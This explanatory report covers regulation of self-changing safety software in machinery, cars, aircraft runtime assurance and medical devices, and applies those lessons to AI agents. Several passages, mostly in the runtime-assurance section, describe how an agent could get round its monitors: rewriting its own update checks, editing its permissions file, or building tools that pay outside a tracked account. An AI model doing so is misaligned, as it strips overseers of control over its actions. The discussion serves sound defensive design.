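Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets safety requirements for machinery sold in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. An official correction changed the date from 14 January.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before sale. A safety component is a physical or digital part, sold separately, that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. For many other kinds of machinery, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. The rule also covers self-evolving safety systems built into a machine, but the independent body then has to assess only the safety system.

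The regulation allows machines to learn in use. The risk assessment it requires must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine that operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

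Manufacturers must also make it possible to reconstruct what happened. The machine must record data about its safety software's decisions and keep the data for one year. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years after each upload. But if a machine changes its own weights without an upload, this log alone may not show which weights were active during an accident.

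These requirements are easiest to meet if the manufacturer can define the safe changes in advance. For example, a robot might learn a more efficient path while a fixed controller limits its speed and keeps it inside a fenced area. But nobody can list which weight changes are safe for a camera that keeps learning to recognise people. An update that helps it recognise workers in dark clothing might make it miss someone who is kneeling.

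In one form of the independent assessment, the assessor examines a sample of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that the products it sells match the approved type. The manufacturer must report later modifications that could affect compliance. This works for a frozen model with occasional updates, but a component that learns continuously could start to differ from the sample on its first day in a factory.

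The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear whether the special rule covers frozen models. The term ordinarily suggests a system that changes itself in use, and the regulation's introduction excludes software that cannot learn or evolve. But a frozen network's behaviour evolved through machine learning during training, and the phrase "partially self-evolving" could include such a network. A manufacturer of a frozen person-detection camera therefore cannot be certain from the wording alone whether an independent assessment is compulsory. The EU AI Act, a separate law, may impose other duties.

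A camera that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly falls under the rule, but its assessor would have little technical guidance. TR 5469 would place the camera at level A1, and the table in TR 5469 allows learning at that level only during development.

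## Cars: learned settings, software updates and ISO 26262

Cars have adjusted their own settings since the 1980s, when engine controllers began to learn corrections to the fuel supply and store them after the driver switched off the engine. ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, allows this. Manufacturers now also send new software to many of these cars wirelessly, in over-the-air updates. The rules treat these updates very differently from the learned fuel correction.

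### What ISO 26262 restricts

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. Synopsys' *Meeting ISO 26262 software standards*, a guide from a vendor of code-checking tools, discusses two tables from Part 6, one on coding guidelines and one on design principles. Both tables grade their entries by safety level, as IEC 61508 does, but the grades sometimes differ. The coding table from the 2011 edition, which the tool vendor LDRA reproduces, highly recommends restricted language subsets at all four ASILs, while IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for or against them below SIL 3.

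The standard does not appear to name self-modifying code, but two of its design principles come close to excluding it. The first is to avoid dynamic objects, which are pieces of memory that a program requests as it runs, unless the program tests them on creation. If memory runs out, a braking function may not get the space it needs. The second is to avoid hidden data flow and control flow, so that a reader of the source code can see which values affect which, and what runs next. A program that overwrites its own branch instruction breaks this principle, because the source still contains a branch that the processor no longer takes. The standard recommends both principles at ASIL A and highly recommends them from B to D. A developer who departs from them needs a rationale.

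A neural network can easily satisfy both principles. Its code multiplies arrays of fixed size in a fixed order, even if somebody replaces every weight.

ISO 26262's rules on calibration data are more relevant to weights. Calibration data are values that engineers apply after building the program, such as an engine's idling speed. Developers must specify each value's valid range, purpose and known dependence on other values, and must provide a way to detect unintended changes. The data may not contain executable or interpretable code. Weights are numbers, but they would break this rule if a neural network is, as Alexander and colleagues described it, a fixed program that interprets learned rules. Even if weights don't count as code, nobody can state the purpose of each one or its dependence on millions of others.

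For other changes, ISO 26262 requires much the same procedure of request, impact analysis and authorisation as IEC 61508.

### A fuel correction within fixed limits

A petrol engine needs about 14.7 grams of air for each gram of fuel. The controller measures the air mass *m*ₐ and calculates the fuel mass as

*m*_f = (*m*ₐ/14.7)(1 + *c*)

where *c* is a learned correction that starts at zero. A sensor in the exhaust measures the leftover oxygen. If there is too much, the engine is getting too little fuel, so the controller raises *c*. If there is too little, the controller lowers it. Real controllers use one fast correction and one slow one, and often store different slow corrections for different speeds and loads, but the principle is the same.

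Suppose engineers limit the learned correction *c* to between −0.2 and +0.2. As the injectors clog with age, they deliver only 92 percent of the fuel the controller commands. The controller learns a correction of about +0.087, since 1.087 × 0.92 is roughly 1, and the engine runs normally. Later a hose splits and lets in unmeasured air, and the engine now needs a correction of +0.3. The controller stops at +0.2 and turns on a warning light.

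Two cars of the same model may therefore inject different amounts of fuel under identical conditions, even though both run the approved software. Before release, the engineers chose which variable the software would adjust, the learning rule, the limits, and what the software would do on reaching a limit. They could also test the engine at both ends of the range and at points between.

The limits do not guarantee correct learning. A faulty sensor that always reports too much oxygen would push *c* to +0.2 in a healthy engine. The engineers have to show that the engine is still safe at that setting, even though it wastes fuel.

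### A network retrained on fleet data

A manufacturer might collect difficult scenes from customers' cars, use them to retrain a pedestrian-detection network at its data centre, and send the new weights to every car. The cars' program code may stay the same, but tests of the old weights do not show how the new ones behave.

| | Learned fuel correction | Retrained driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what makes the change? | The car | The manufacturer |
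| What changes? | One number or a small table, different in each car | Up to millions of weights, the same in each car |
| Did engineers define the permitted values before approval? | Yes | No |
| Do the original tests cover the new behaviour? | Yes, if they covered the range | Not in general |
| Is there a new software version? | No | Yes |

Whether new values count as a design change depends on whether the existing evidence already covers them, as with parameter data under DO-178C. The fuel correction therefore counts as operation of an approved design, even though the car makes it automatically. The retrained network is a change to the design, despite human supervision.

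The same test applies to less familiar features. A car might learn its owner's preferred following distance, but only between 1.5 and 3 seconds. If engineers have shown that the car is safe throughout that range, the learning is part of the approved design. If the car instead retrained its pedestrian detector overnight, it would be changing its design without a release.

### Hazards without a fault

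ISO 26262 covers only part of the risk from a retrained network. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011) limits the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance. The standard therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian detector that runs as programmed, on fault-free hardware, but fails to recognise somebody carrying a large umbrella.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. They may come from an incomplete specification, the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual road layout, that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They classify scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. This work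 continues after release because customers' cars encounter situations that test drivers did not.

Retraining can undo some of this work without introducing a single fault. Take a test set with 9,000 pedestrians in daylight and 1,000 at dusk:

| Network | Missed in daylight | Missed at dusk | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 (1%) | 20 (2%) | 110 (1.1%) |
| Retrained | 45 (0.5%) | 40 (4%) | 85 (0.85%) |

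These invented figures show a network that is better overall but twice as likely to miss a pedestrian at dusk. A manufacturer that compared only the totals would release it. Separate results for dusk would reveal the problem, but the engineers would have those results only if they had already identified dusk as a triggering condition.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. Its scope statement does not single out AI that keeps learning after release. It does cover work after release, when manufacturers collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the safety argument and develop the AI further. This suits a manufacturer that retrains a network between releases. If a network changed its weights on every journey, the safety argument would be out of date long before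 the next review.

### UN Regulation No. 156

Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell cars built to it. A software update could give a car features or behaviour that the authority never examined. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem. Its objective, according to *UN Regulation 156* (Zastrow, 2021), a presentation from the carmaker Stellantis, is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with its type approval and continues to comply.

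UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), as published in the Official Journal, requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the approval authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. Britain's approval authority audits the system and interviews people involved, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

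Before a manufacturer sends out a retrained lane-keeping network, it first has to identify which other systems depend on that network, which may include the display that warns the driver to take over. It then lists the target cars and checks that the update is compatible with the last known hardware and software in each. Next, it assesses whether the update would affect any type-approved system, including whether it adds or enables a function that was absent at approval and whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle. The manufacturer must also consider other systems that the car needs for safe operation, even if they have no type approval.

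According to Zastrow, if an update affects the approval, the manufacturer needs an extended or new approval before it sends the software to registered cars. Otherwise, the manufacturer can send the update without asking the authority. Either way, it must record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification.

A car can carry several software identification numbers, called RXSWINs, each tied to one regulation. *RE3*, a page on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, explains that the X stands for the regulation's number, such as 79 for steering. Inspectors can read an RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must change it when a software modification leads to an extended or new approval, but not for every minor correction, so the number alone does not identify the exact program. To identify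 the program, the manufacturer keeps a register that links each RXSWIN to software versions and to checksums or similar data that reveal alterations.

*UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's English copy, also requires that a car be able to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. The car must have enough power for the update and for any recovery. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car until installation finishes.

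This requirement covers only failed installations. If the lane-keeping network installed correctly but then steered badly on wet roads, the requirement would not make the car return to the old version. The manufacturer would have to notice the problem and send a correction or the earlier software.

### Automated driving and recalls

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted new rules for self-driving cars, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the draft type-approval regulation, No. 185. It will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter timeline, with the rules expected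 to enter into force in about a month.

Manufacturers will have to show that an automated driving system drives at least as safely as a competent human. They will need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and they must monitor and report its performance on the road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely more on this management system, a safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

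This approach suits frequently updated software better, since a manufacturer can revise a safety case for each release. But it leaves open how large a change may be before the authority must review the system again. In May 2026, the drafting group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles was still collecting literature and agreeing on terms that year.

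The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can act on safety defects afterwards. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed across the fleet in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more illegal passes after the update. Waymo could deliver the new software quickly and identify which vehicles had it, but this did not show that the software had solved the problem.

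### What AI developers could borrow

An AI developer can copy the identified version directly, as long as the register covers an agent's lasting scaffolding as well as its weights.

Carmakers commonly release updates in stages, although Regulation No. 156 does not require it. They send an update to a small share of cars and wait before sending it to the rest. Suppose 1,000 cars drive 30 miles a day for ten days without a particular dangerous error. By the calculation in the previous section, the manufacturer can be 95% confident after those 300,000 miles that the error occurs less than about once in 100,000 miles. A trial of this size can catch common faults, but Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a new version could be many times deadlier than the old one and still pass. An AI developer could run a new version on many more tasks in ten days, but would also have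 difficulty detecting rare, severe failures.

Part of rollback is also easy to copy. A developer that has kept an agent's old weights and prompts can restore them within minutes, but it cannot recall an email the agent has sent. If the developer leaves the agent's memory in place, the restored version may also read instructions that the faulty version wrote.

The duty to detect changes that affect a system's approval is harder to apply to AI. A carmaker can compare an update with a written approval that lists systems, parameters and test results. A general-purpose AI agent seldom has such a list, so its developer would first have to decide which properties matter, such as refusing to delete files without permission, and how much each may change before someone outside the development team must review the agent again.

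Even with such a list, Regulation No. 156 depends on the manufacturer making the change. It defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade software to a new version, and its definition of software includes data, so new weights sent to a car clearly qualify. If a car changed its own weights, there might be no package to assess, no list of target vehicles and no interval between making the change and installing it. The identification rule also applies when the manufacturer modifies the software, so a car that retrained itself could keep its old RXSWIN while behaving differently.

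A developer could restore the missing step by making an AI system submit each proposed change as a package and wait for the checks, which somebody else would have to run or at least control. The certificate for a carmaker's update system is evidence about a particular organisation and its procedures, and the carmaker must tell the authority about any change that affects the certificate's relevance. An AI system that could rewrite its own update procedure could remove the check for approval-relevant changes and then pass every later update.

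## Runtime assurance: a fixed monitor around a component that changes

The rules for car updates require somebody to check each change before it takes effect. Runtime assurance lets engineers skip that check by limiting what the changing component can do. A trusted monitor tracks the system's behavior in operation and switches control to a trusted fallback before the untrusted component can cause an accident.

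The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, runs the system most of the time. A simpler baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have proved it safe. A decision module checks the system at short intervals and switches to the baseline controller if waiting longer could make recovery impossible. The F-15's switch back to its conventional controller followed this pattern, and a reactor's separate shutdown system is similar.

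According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. With Simplex, engineers can use a new controller sooner because they only have to verify the simpler parts around it.

### The safe set and the recoverable set

A moving vehicle cannot stop instantly, so the monitor has to act before the danger arrives. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA and the FAA, set out how to choose the moment. They define three sets of states, each inside the one before:

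- The safe set contains the states in which the system is operating acceptably, with a margin for errors in measurement and modelling.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the system to a stable condition, within a set time and without leaving the safe set on the way.
- The smallest set contains the states from which the system will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the untrusted controller does in the meantime. The untrusted controller may stay in charge only here.

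Suppose an untrusted neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback cuts the engine's power and brakes in a straight line. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the car by 5 m/s². At speed *v*, the car needs a stopping distance of

*D*(*v*) = 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2 × 5)

At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while braking, 50 metres in total. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it has left the recoverable set.

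The monitor also needs a margin, because the network could press the accelerator just after a check. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. It would then need about 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor must take over if the obstacle is nearer than about 53.4 metres. If the distance sensor could be wrong by 2 metres, that threshold rises to about 55.4 metres.

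A short proof shows that the car never hits the obstacle. If the car is in the smallest set at one check, it will be in the recoverable set at the next. If it is still in the smallest set then, the network may continue. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can stop the car in time because the car is still in the recoverable set. The same argument applies at every later check.

This calculation does not depend on how the network works. The network could have a billion weights, retrain itself between checks or give random commands, and the monitor would still act at 53.4 metres. A bad network would make the car brake more often, which is annoying but does not invalidate the proof.

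The proof does depend on the car and the road. If rain halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still triggered braking at 53.4 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 13.5 m/s.

Full braking is a crude response, so some designs filter the untrusted controller's commands instead of replacing them. Thirty metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop if its speed is 15 m/s or less. A filter could let the network keep driving but limit the car's speed to 15 m/s minus a margin, and lower that limit as the car got closer.

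Another variant, Black-Box Simplex, does not require a proof in advance that the fallback is safe. At each step, the decision module checks whether a short sequence of commands would keep the system safe, and stores the latest sequence that passed. If a new sequence fails the check, the system carries out the stored one.

### Turning the architecture into a certification practice

In 2017, the standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard on runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft, and revised it in 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the two editions the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance, and it calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

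ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition, calls the untrusted part the "complex function". This can be any component that developers did not build to accepted aviation practices such as DO-178C, including a neural network or a part designed for cars. The monitor, the switch, the fallback and the component that checks incoming sensor data must all meet the assurance level set by the safety assessment. The requirements for these parts are stricter when the complex function could do more harm.

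The standard separates the limit at which the monitor acts from the limit the system must never cross. In the car example, these are 53.4 metres and zero. If the system crosses the second limit, runtime assurance has failed. Designers must account for all the time between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and must prevent dangerous jolts when control is transferred. They should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms and stop the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

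Designers must also calculate where the protection works. ASTM defines this coverage as

*D*_RTA = *D*_RF ∩ *D*_M

where *D*_RF is the set of conditions in which the fallback can keep the system safe, and *D*_M is the set in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour. The system may operate only where the two overlap. If the car's sensor sees only 40 metres ahead, driving at 20 m/s is outside the coverage even though the brakes work perfectly.

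One purpose of the 2021 revision was to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. Still, ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. Following the standard also doesn't guarantee approval. When the committee wrote it, regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions.

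Peterson and colleagues estimated how much work the approach would save on a hypothetical electric air taxi based on an Uber reference design. The taxi had an advanced automatic landing program, with simpler controls as the fallback. They estimated that the original certification would take 848 software assurance activities instead of 880. A later update to the advanced program could take as few as one-seventh as many activities as it would without the approach, because the developers would not have to verify the monitor again.

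The sevenfold figure comes from a hypothetical update, and a count of activities does not show how long each one takes. Peterson and colleagues also realised during the study that defining the monitor's limits would take substantial effort, which they had not measured. Runtime assurance would probably help most when a developer expects to update the untrusted part often.

The air taxi's fallback needed a highly trained pilot. The company planned to employ less experienced pilots later, who might find the fallback's simpler controls too difficult. The fallback could then become unsafe even if its software did not change.

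### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

ASTM's main example is an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, like the Auto GCAS that has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. Here the untrusted function is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

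Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists Auto GCAS's priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them could be dangerous or lead them to switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. It can wait that long because engineers know how the aircraft will respond to the recovery manoeuvre.

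During 103 test flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the rule for failure-free demands in the section on industrial safety gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave these totals as minimums when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

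Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but the pilots it protects differ from one another, learn from experience and get tired. It protects them without a model of how they think.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and test new controllers. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that AI agents trained in simulation flew it on 12 test flights from 1 to 16 December 2022. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. An official credited this speed to the aircraft's system of "safety trips".

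According to the aviation news service The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within its safe operating range. It dates from the late 1990s, and its core did not change when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

In 2023 the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights.

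These flights are good evidence that developers can change an untrusted controller quickly if the protection around it stays fixed. They are weaker evidence for a system that learns as it operates, because the official accounts describe engineers updating the agents between flights. In the FAA's terms, the agents are learned AI. The flights also had more protection than a monitor and a fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned formation flight, describes a collision monitor combined with the aircraft's own safety trips and a human safety pilot. The team planned every scenario and simulated it before the flight.

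Filters have also been tested on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 in which a filter blended a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to push the aircraft past its limits. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, and also flew an outside developer's agent. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights in one of the experiments.

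Phan and colleagues have proposed the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains a neural controller while the system runs but leaves the certified monitor and fallback unchanged.

### What has to be true for it to work

Runtime assurance depends on four conditions. The monitor must be able to measure how close the system is to danger. The fallback must be safe in every state in which the monitor might switch to it. The monitor must have enough time to make the switch, which was the problem with the F-15's first monitor. And the changing component must not be able to alter the monitor, its limits or the measurements it uses.

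Some limits on AI agents meet these conditions well. Suppose an agent that buys cloud services may spend $100 a month, and a separate payment service refuses anything above that. The agent has spent $70 and signed a contract that will cost another $25 next week. A monitor that counted only past payments would allow $30 more, but the agent can safely spend only $5. The contract is like the car's momentum, because the $25 will be spent even if the agent stops now.

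An operating system can similarly prevent a coding agent from changing files outside one folder. This limit holds even if the agent rewrites its prompts or retrains its model, just as the car's stopping distance doesn't depend on the network.

| Limit on the agent | What the monitor can check | Fallback | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Past payments and existing commitments | Refuse the payment | The agent buys the wrong thing within its budget |
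| Files it may change | The location of each file | Refuse the change | The agent writes faulty code in a permitted file |
| Deleting data | Whether a tested backup exists | Restore the backup | The backup lacks the latest entries |
| No harmful messages | Only an estimate of harm | Withhold the message | The monitor misjudges it, or holds back an urgent warning |

The separation can easily break down in software. Developers often let a coding agent edit a whole project, and the project may include the file that sets the agent's permissions. They need to keep that file where the agent cannot write to it, and to take spending figures from the payment service's records rather than the agent's report.

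An agent that writes software can also give itself new abilities. The car's margin relied on a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², whatever the network commanded. The equivalent assumption for an agent is that the list of actions it can take is fixed. If it writes a tool that pays through a different account, the payment service can no longer track all its spending. A developer could let the agent rewrite its own prompts within such limits, but new accounts, passwords and network connections would need outside approval.

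A car approaches an obstacle gradually, but an agent can delete a database or send a confidential file in a single step, so the monitor has to check each such action before it happens. Even then, the harm may come much later and somewhere else. For example, an agent might stay within every file limit while writing a program with a security flaw that exposes customers' data after somebody installs it months later.

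### No safe set for harm in general

Engineers agree that a car should not hit a pedestrian, and they can measure how far the car is from one. Nobody has a comparable measure for whether an email is manipulative, or whether medical advice will hurt the person who follows it. The answer depends on who reads the message and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Without a safe set, engineers cannot calculate a recoverable set either. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes monitors, guardrails and fallbacks for agents built on language models. One of its layers corrects a physical control command as little as possible to keep the system within its limits, and triggers a safe stop if no correction will work. This layer needs equations that predict how the system will respond to each command. Engineers have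 such equations for a robot arm, but they have none that predict how people will respond to an email.

A second AI model could judge the agent's actions instead. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this idea to agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate can guarantee that no change goes through without passing the required review, but not that the review is right, because its judgement of what the change means is probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial operators, also separates the model that proposes an action from the evaluator that decides whether it is acceptable, but it does not claim the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

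Such a judge is still useful, and developers can keep it frozen while the agent changes. But they measured its error rate on the actions of earlier versions of the agent, and that rate may no longer apply if a new version proposes different kinds of action. The proof for the car doesn't have this problem, because it covers every command the network could give.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems that control physical equipment. Simplex would restrict a learned controller's authority to conditions where the safety assumptions hold. The same approach could work for an AI agent that controls a pump or a robot, because engineers can measure those machines' limits.

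### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest fallback for an AI agent is to stop it. This is usually safe if the agent is drafting a report, but not if it is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new database. Some records might then exist in both places and others in neither. Developers can often solve this with transactions, groups of changes that the database either completes in full or cancels. The monitor can then stop the agent between transactions.

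Transactions do not help if people rely on the agent to keep a service running. If it directs ambulances, stopping it leaves the next call unanswered, so the fallback has to take over the work. A trained person could do this, but only if they are available and can understand the situation quickly enough. The X-62A's safety pilots were already in the cockpit, while someone who supervises 50 agents from an office might need several minutes to find out what one of them was doing.

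The last approved version of the agent could also serve as the fallback. Peterson and colleagues suggest something similar for aircraft, in which the original certified controller backs up newer, uncertified software. The old version would have to take over from whatever state the new one left behind. If the new version had changed the format of the dispatch records, the old one might be unable to read them, so developers would need to test the handover as well as the old version.

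## Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A runtime monitor works only if it can measure the danger, which it often can't do for software that reads medical images. If an X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, no sensor detects the mistake, and a monitor that could reliably catch it would have to read X-rays better than the program does. Regulators therefore try to determine whether each version is good enough before doctors use it.

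In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to change it significantly generally has to file another submission, usually a 510(k), in which it argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If developers improve a device's software by retraining it on new images, every retraining could need its own submission.

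In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The law covers every kind of device. The FDA's current advice on AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

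Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance or have a plan, but an authorised plan is binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan becomes part of the device's description, so the manufacturer has to follow it exactly. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized.

### The three parts of a plan

The guidance's previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes a hypothetical device that checks hospital patients' chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the manufacturer has tested it with two makes of X-ray machine and wants to be able to add others.

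The plan starts with a description of the modifications. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Here, they might be retraining on new images to improve accuracy and supporting additional X-ray machines that meet a stated minimum image quality. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the software, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will implement the changes.

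The modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The two most important measures in the tests are sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity, the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. Suppose the protocol requires the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above 90% and specificity above 85%. The developers who train the model have no access to the test images.

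If the retrained software flags 376 of 400 misplaced tubes, its measured sensitivity is 94%, and it passes because the 95% confidence interval starts at about 91%. With only 100 misplaced tubes in the test set, the same sensitivity would fail, because the interval would start at about 87%. If the software doesn't flag 1,408 of 1,600 correctly placed tubes, its specificity is 88%, with an interval starting at about 86%, so it passes on that measure too.

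The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. If a manufacturer checked only against the previous version and tolerated a loss of half a percentage point each time, ten updates could lower performance by five points.

The agency also asks what will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. Even if they never see the images, an inadequate version can pass by chance. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the developers try 20, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the results are independent. A locked test set therefore becomes less reliable with repeated use, and the protocol needs a way to replace it or limit the attempts.

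The last part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. For example, retraining the software for a new machine could make it worse on the old ones. Increasing its sensitivity could also produce so many false alarms that urgent images no longer stand out in the queue.

### Inside and outside the plan

The table applies the FDA's reasoning to the feeding-tube software.

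| Proposed change | Inside the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new images from the two original machines | Yes, if it passes | The plan lists it, and the protocol covers the tests |
| Add a third machine with good enough images | Yes, if it passes on that machine's images | The same |
| Release a version with 97% sensitivity and 82% specificity | No | It is below the specificity floor |
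| Retrain as planned, but change how experts decide which tubes are misplaced | No | The change is on the list, but the method is not the agreed one |
| Use the software on children, if the FDA authorised it for adults | No | The patients are outside the intended use |
| Flag collapsed lungs as well, with equal accuracy | No | This is a new use |

If a change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer has to decide whether the ordinary rules require a new submission, which they normally do for a significant change. The manufacturer doesn't release a version that fails its tests.

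The collapsed-lung case shows that accuracy alone is not enough. The manufacturer could train the new function on the same images and reach the same sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA would never have considered what happens when doctors rely on it.

In another of the agency's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The new model unexpectedly predicts instability before it begins. This could help patients far more than the improvement the manufacturer intended, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer would need to make a new submission before marketing the device for prediction.

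A manufacturer also cannot get round a limit by rewriting the plan. International regulators take the same view in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published in August 2026. They say that revising an authorised plan will probably require new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it. They also want plans to be "focused and bounded" and to stay within the device's original intended use.

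Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been updated in this way. As *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes, the retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to check that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. The model is frozen between updates.

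### How common the plans are

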